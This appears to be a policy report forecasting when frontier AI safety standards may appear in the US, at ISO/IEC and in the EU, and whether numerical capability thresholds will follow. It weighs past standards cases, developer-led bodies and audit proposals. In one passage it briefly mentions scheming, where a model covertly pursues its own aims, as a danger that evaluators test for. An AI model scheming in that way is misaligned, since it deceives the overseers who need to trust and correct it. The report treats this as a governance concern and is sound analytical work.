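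Long consultation does not guarantee acceptance. According to Narayanan and colleagues, setting an OSHA standard takes more than seven years, and workers or businesses still challenge almost every one in court. They also point out that people go on suffering preventable harm while a committee deliberates. They advise setting reasonable timelines, expecting the first version to be imperfect and checking regularly whether it works.

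That advice depends on a body's ability to revise what it publishes. The ISSB amended IFRS S2 less than eight months after proposing the changes. The IASB withdrew IFRIC 3 in 2005 after finding that it did not work, and has not replaced it.

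## When frontier AI standards may arrive, and in what form

The ISSB could amend IFRS S2 quickly because the standard was already published, but frontier AI has no first version to amend. Past cases suggest that an American standard will come out around the start of 2029. An international standard with checkable requirements and a European harmonised standard would follow in the early 2030s, if at all. A shared numerical threshold for when a capability becomes too dangerous is the least likely to appear, and would more likely come from a government than from a private body.

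### Four milestones

People can mean very different events by "frontier AI standards", so each needs its own forecast.

A US consensus standard is the easiest milestone to reach. It requires INCITS, or another ANSI-accredited body, to publish a text specifically about the risks of frontier AI. That text can be guidance, so the body could meet the milestone without codifying any risk.

An ISO/IEC standard with requirements for frontier AI would have to address dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, and an auditor would have to be able to check a developer against it. ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements but does not specifically address those dangers, and the specification SC 42 is writing on testing text-generating systems only describes methods.

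In Europe, the milestone is an Official Journal reference for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models, because the presumption of conformity starts there.

To set a numerical threshold for a dangerous capability, a standards body needs at least two competing developers to accept the same number and the same named test. For example, it might require extra safeguards once a model raises beginners' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks ten percentage points above that of beginners with only a search engine. State laws already contain numbers, such as the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer under New York's act, but those determine which companies a law covers and don't measure danger.

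### First dates from past cases

The table adds a past pace to a starting date for each milestone.

| Milestone | Clock starts | Faster pace | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consensus standard | June 2026, project announced | 2.6 years: January 2029 | 4 years: June 2030 |
| ISO/IEC standard with requirements | May 2027, assumed approval | 2.7 years: January 2030 | 4 years: May 2031 |
| EU harmonised standard for general-purpose models | February 2027, assumed request | 3.4 years: mid-2030 | 4.4 years: mid-2031 |
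| Numerical threshold | First weaker text, July 2025 or January 2029 | 6 years: mid-2031 | 6 years: early 2035 |

The American date is the firmest because the project already exists, ANSI having announced it on 16 June 2026. The faster pace is the average drafting time for ordinary European standards in 2024, and the slower one is the median for the earlier cases with unfinished projects included. If drafting took 19 to 22 months, as it did in the four fastest of the ten cases with known drafting times, the standard would appear between January and April 2028.

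SC 42 has not yet opened a project on frontier AI. Its preliminary item on the safety of AI models was new in May 2026, according to Z/Yen, and can stay at that stage for 24 months before members must vote. The table assumes a vote after 12 months, and a vote at 24 months would make both dates a year later. The 2.7-year figure is the average for ordinary European standards based on ISO or IEC texts.

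The dates in the European row are optimistic. They depend on the Commission adopting a request early in 2027 and on later stages moving at either the pace of EN 18286 or the 2024 average. But the Commission had made no such request by October 2026, and preparing one takes 1.7 years on average. If officials began in December 2026 and every stage took the average time, the reference would appear in January 2033.

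The forecast in the threshold row has the weakest basis. Only one of the 14 published standards, SA8000, set limits on outcomes in its first text. When a body tightened a weak text, the median gap was six years. That gives mid-2031 if the EU's Code of Practice counts as the weak text, or early 2035 if the American standard does. The tighter texts were mostly accounting rules and management systems, and none limited harm, so even 2035 may be too early.

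### How far the models could move in 2.6 years

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

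Over an average drafting time of 2.6 years, or 31.2 months, the horizon would double 8.7 times and grow about 400-fold, from 27 hours to about 11,000 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Even in the 19 months that FASB needed for crypto assets, it would grow 39-fold, to about half a year of work.

The trend may not last that long. If the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would grow only about 20-fold in 2.6 years. If the current pace continued for the five years between ISO's reviews of a standard, the horizon would grow 100,000-fold, to roughly 1,400 working years, and nobody could build a test with tasks that long. The calculation can still help a committee decide what to require. Suppose its first draft demands extra safeguards for any model that can finish an eight-hour hacking task. Under anything like the current trend, every new frontier model would pass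 that mark before the standard came out, so the rule would no longer distinguish between them. A requirement to test each model and justify its release would not go out of date in the same way.

Lists of dangers also go out of date. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, when GPT-4 was the latest public model. It did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, though evaluators were testing OpenAI's models for it about a year later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a similar point about laws that define frontier models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Many of these definitions would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

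### What differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI has few developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, the same number that the Frontier Model Forum had counted eight months earlier. FASB received more than 1,700 letters on stock options, whereas a committee on frontier AI could seat all twelve companies. But on so small a committee, each company would have more power to delay a standard, and more reason to. In the simple war of attrition model, the average delay is the value of winning divided by twice the monthly cost of holding out. If two developers each valued having their own testing method in the standard at $1 billion, and deadlock cost each $10 million a month, the average delay would be 50 months. The developers have supported the American project so far, but nobody has yet had to give up anything for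 it.

The committee also has plenty of existing text to copy. METR noted in 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues list the Code of Practice and NIST's generative AI profile among recent blueprints. But the ISO 45001 votes showed that voters may still object when a committee has a text to copy.

Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, probably before the American standard exists. The requirement gives auditors and developers a reason to want a common standard. It may also reduce demand for one, because auditors who have to start in 2028 will settle on another document, such as the Code of Practice, and may then see little need to switch.

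AI can help draft standards. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reports that the two bodies have set out which AI tools their committees may use and who remains responsible for the results. ANSI also scheduled a session at its July summit on how American standards bodies use AI and faster review. The time saved is probably modest. In a 31-month ISO project, comment periods and votes take about six months at their default lengths. If writing and answering comments takes half of the remaining 25 months, and AI cuts that work by a third, the project ends about four months sooner. Better models could save more time, but delegates would still need time to consult the people they represent.

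Immature measurement makes all of this harder. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the summit discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might proceed) in place of data that does not exist yet, and how to write standards abstractly enough to last. That suggests the American committee will deal with poor measurement by writing a more general text, as the drafters of EN 18286 did, rather than waiting for better data. If so, immature measurement will barely delay the first three milestones but could hold up a numerical threshold indefinitely.

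### Ranges and probabilities

This report's estimates below start from the earlier cases, but several steps rely on judgement. Another careful forecaster could easily put most of the figures at least ten points higher or lower.

| Milestone | Most plausible period | Chance by the end of that period | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consensus standard | Spring 2028 to end of 2030 | 75% | 75% |
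| ISO/IEC standard with requirements | 2029 to 2033 | 30% | 15% |
| EU harmonised standard for general-purpose models | Mid-2030 to end of 2033 | 30% | 5% |
| Numerical threshold from a private body | Mid-2031 to end of 2035 | 10% | Under 5% |

The end of 2030 is 54 months after the American project began. An estimated 58% of earlier projects had produced a standard by that age, using the Kaplan–Meier method to account for unfinished projects. Supportive developers, existing texts to copy and the Illinois audits justify a higher estimate of 75% for the American project. The remaining 25% covers the chance that the committee deadlocks or never finishes the text, or that the work moves to another body.

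The ISO/IEC estimate is based on three probabilities: that national bodies approve a project in time (70%), that the text contains requirements and not only guidance (50%), and that the committee finishes by the end of 2033 (75%). Their product is about 26%. SC 42 could also adopt an American text once it is finished, which adds a few percentage points. The chance of requirements is only 50%, despite the precedent of ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO and IEC began with guidance on most of the risks covered earlier, and because the countries that would have to agree on rules for frontier AI include some that are competing to build it.

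For Europe, the estimate is an even chance that the Commission adopts a request by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that the standard then reaches the Official Journal within five years. At EN 18286's pace, the standard would reach the Journal by the end of 2030 only if the Commission adopted a request by early August 2027.

The 10% chance of a numerical threshold is slightly higher than the share of cases that set outcome limits at the start, which was one in 14. If a threshold set by a government agency also counted, the chance by the end of 2035 would be nearer 35%, because an agency does not need the consent of competing companies.

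### How published forecasts compare

Few published forecasts are available for comparison. In a November 2025 report, Bertuzzi forecast legal certainty in Europe no earlier than 2030 and noted that changes in technology or the law could make the standards less relevant. The calculations above are consistent with 2030 as the earliest date but suggest a later one. For a reference at the start of 2030, the Commission would have needed to adopt its request by about August 2026, and it had not.

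Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk whom Pistillo cites, suggested in 2024 that emphasis on formal industry standards might grow within a couple of years. The American project started roughly within that period. This fits the earlier pattern of standards work beginning a few years after companies adopt their own practices, though the pattern doesn't help predict when the work will end.

Committees' target dates are less reliable than either, given how far the AI Act standards slipped, and INCITS has not announced one. A draft for public comment before the end of 2027 would make an early American standard much more likely. If there is still no draft by the end of 2028, the 75% estimate should fall to about half.

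### A shorter route through the developers' own body

Developers may not wait for INCITS. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

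Such a body could publish within about two years. Visa took about that long to get its own security programme from announcement to operation, and the Council on Economic Priorities finished SA8000 in 14 months. At those speeds, an authority that opened in January 2027 would publish between March 2028 and the start of 2029. It has perhaps an even chance of publishing requirements by the end of 2028. Those requirements would codify part of the risk before any of the four milestones, although a text by three companies would not be a consensus standard.

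The planned authority's weak point is enforcement. The developers modeled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. The planned authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, since the companies' first plan for a body under federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. Visa could fine a bank, and a bank could stop handling a shop's payments, but it is hard to see who could similarly penalize a developer that left the authority or never joined.

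The new authority would also compete with INCITS for the same experts. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum, a NIST-led consortium and the Appia Foundation, which aims to make developers' practices compatible across countries and suppliers. If the authority finishes its text first, INCITS could save time by adopting much of it. Or the developers could decide that their own text is enough and send fewer experts to the committee, where they have to consider other participants' views.

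### Process first, thresholds last

The first texts will probably prescribe processes and disclosure. INCITS describes its project as a framework for the whole cycle of managing risk, which is the usual shape of a management-system standard. A developer that followed it would probably have to do the following:

- list the dangers it looks for and explain why it left others out
- test each model before release and after major updates, and keep the results
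- name someone who can stop a release
- give reasons for treating the remaining risk as acceptable
- report serious incidents in a set format

A company could do all of this and still accept more risk than its competitor, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. California law likewise requires developers to publish and follow frameworks of their own design. The White House commitment of September 2026 also relies on internal controls, along with outside audits. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting, so developers may agree on how to measure a capability well before they agree on a limit for it.

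Assurance should come next. In climate reporting, the standard for checking reports came 17 months after IFRS S2. For frontier AI, the gap may be shorter, or assurance may come first, because Illinois has fixed the date of its audits and assurance providers are already at work. BriefGlance's *CSAI Foundation Bolsters Agentic AI Security with New Standards, Acquisitions* reports that a subsidiary of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has added an annex on catastrophic risk to its assurance programme, with a rollout from June 2026. RAND, an American research institute, outlines several ways to check developers' security, including a consortium that certifies companies and a government programme that authorises developers for federal use. A certificate issued before requirements are agreed would provide even less assurance than the one Heartland held while thieves were copying its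 card data.

Numerical thresholds will probably come last, because the descriptions that companies use now are a poor starting point. Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies instead agree on precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model that cannot find a flaw in unfamiliar software cannot carry out a new cyber attack by itself. Testers could check for that skill directly, and finding it would give warning before the model could carry out the whole attack. Under this proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would draft the list and a formal body would finish it. This seems the most promising private route to a threshold, but someone would still have to decide how much of each skill is acceptable.

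Governments are better placed to make that decision. They hold the secret information about weapons that a realistic test needs, and the people who would bear the risk can vote them out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months is very short when the measurements are still disputed. Governments may also keep their thresholds secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. A secret threshold might restrain a developer, but outside auditors could not use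 it.

An INCITS draft with numerical limits on what a model may do would most clearly contradict this forecast of the form. Such limits would also become more likely if two or more developers adopted the same number in their own frameworks, because a committee could then copy it. A disaster that investigators traced to one model might push companies to accept a limit quickly, as the Rana Plaza collapse pushed clothing brands to accept inspections, provided that researchers already had a working test. If the American text contains only guidance, the prediction of checkable process requirements will have been too optimistic.

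### Whether anyone should standardise the frontier

Some researchers doubt that formal bodies should try to set standards for frontier AI at all. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts, including people from rival industry groups and people who use standards, with harmful bias in language models as the case study. The interviewees respected the procedures and wide membership of ISO and similar bodies, but said that few organisations adopt international AI standards and that the bodies struggle with contested values and fast-moving technology. One said that some standards writers treat every problem as a job for ISO.

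Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and partner with newer, quicker institutions that would write the "leading-edge" technical specifications. For frontier AI, ISO might then standardise incident reports and the duties of managers, while security institutes and groups such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium, wrote the tests. This fits the record well, since committees have been much better at agreeing on processes than on limits. But how strict this arrangement is would depend on the tests, and the newer institutions include the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under test. Bias is also an older subject with discrimination law behind it, so a division of labour that works for bias may leave formal bodies with very little to do on biological weapons.

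In some industries, a few large buyers get suppliers to adopt a standard by demanding certificates. Drawing on their interviews, Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI's customers are spread across too many sectors to have that power. Adoption of a voluntary standard for frontier AI would therefore depend more on laws than adoption of PCI DSS did.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as a "second-best" solution. They argue that critics compare private standards with an ideal regulator that does not exist. They say open standards bodies draw on more expertise than real governments, adapt faster and work better across borders. They accept that standards are not binding and that industry can capture the process, but think good design and government support can limit both problems.

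The cases only partly support their argument about speed. Four years is faster than OSHA's average of more than seven, but the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice finished in nine months under a regulator's supervision, and California passed its frontier law before any private body had opened a project on the subject. The argument about borders is also weaker now that ISO and IEC have stopped developing two AI standards jointly with the Europeans. Legislators do have trouble keeping up, though. Duball reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the proposals of the House's AI task force obsolete.

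*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI auditing needs a permanent board rather than a fixed standard. The board would have a mandate like FASB's, keep revising how auditors work, and examine a developer's whole process and safety culture as well as its finished models. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, learned to work with images and gained an image generator, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed most of what the later one could do. Other people's inventions can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. For example, a model that writes code may pose no biological risk until better tools for designing organisms exist. Manheim and colleagues also think that accumulating inconsistent, outdated standards does active harm.

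Permanent boards can be slow to address new risks. FASB spent 12 years on derivatives, and the IASB has no room for a new project. But a permanent board makes revision easier, as the ISSB's quick changes to IFRS S2 showed, although the PCI council was also a standing body and updated its standard slowly. A permanent board for frontier AI would therefore probably make the first standard easier to revise but do little to make it arrive sooner. It would also need its own money and staff, or the developers would end up setting its agenda.

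Ball proposes a statute under which the government would authorise and supervise several competing private bodies. A developer could opt in to one, meet its higher standard of care, and in return gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The rules would apply to each company rather than each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The threat of losing legal protection would deter companies from leaving, a problem that the planned Standards Authority leaves open. But the public would give up the right to sue these developers over such harm before anyone knows how well the private bodies work.

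Competition between the bodies is the riskiest part of Ball's proposal. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the labour cases show how strong the pressure to lower standards can be when companies pay their own auditors. The campaign group ARI (2026) would avoid the problem by relying on government examiners and letting only the government impose binding consequences. Private examiners, if a market for them develops, would only supplement the government's. Ball's proposal could keep private expertise and adopt the remedy that researchers tested on pollution audits in Gujarat. The government would assign the private bodies to developers and pay them from a common levy. But developers would then lose the choice of regulator, which is part of their reason to opt in.
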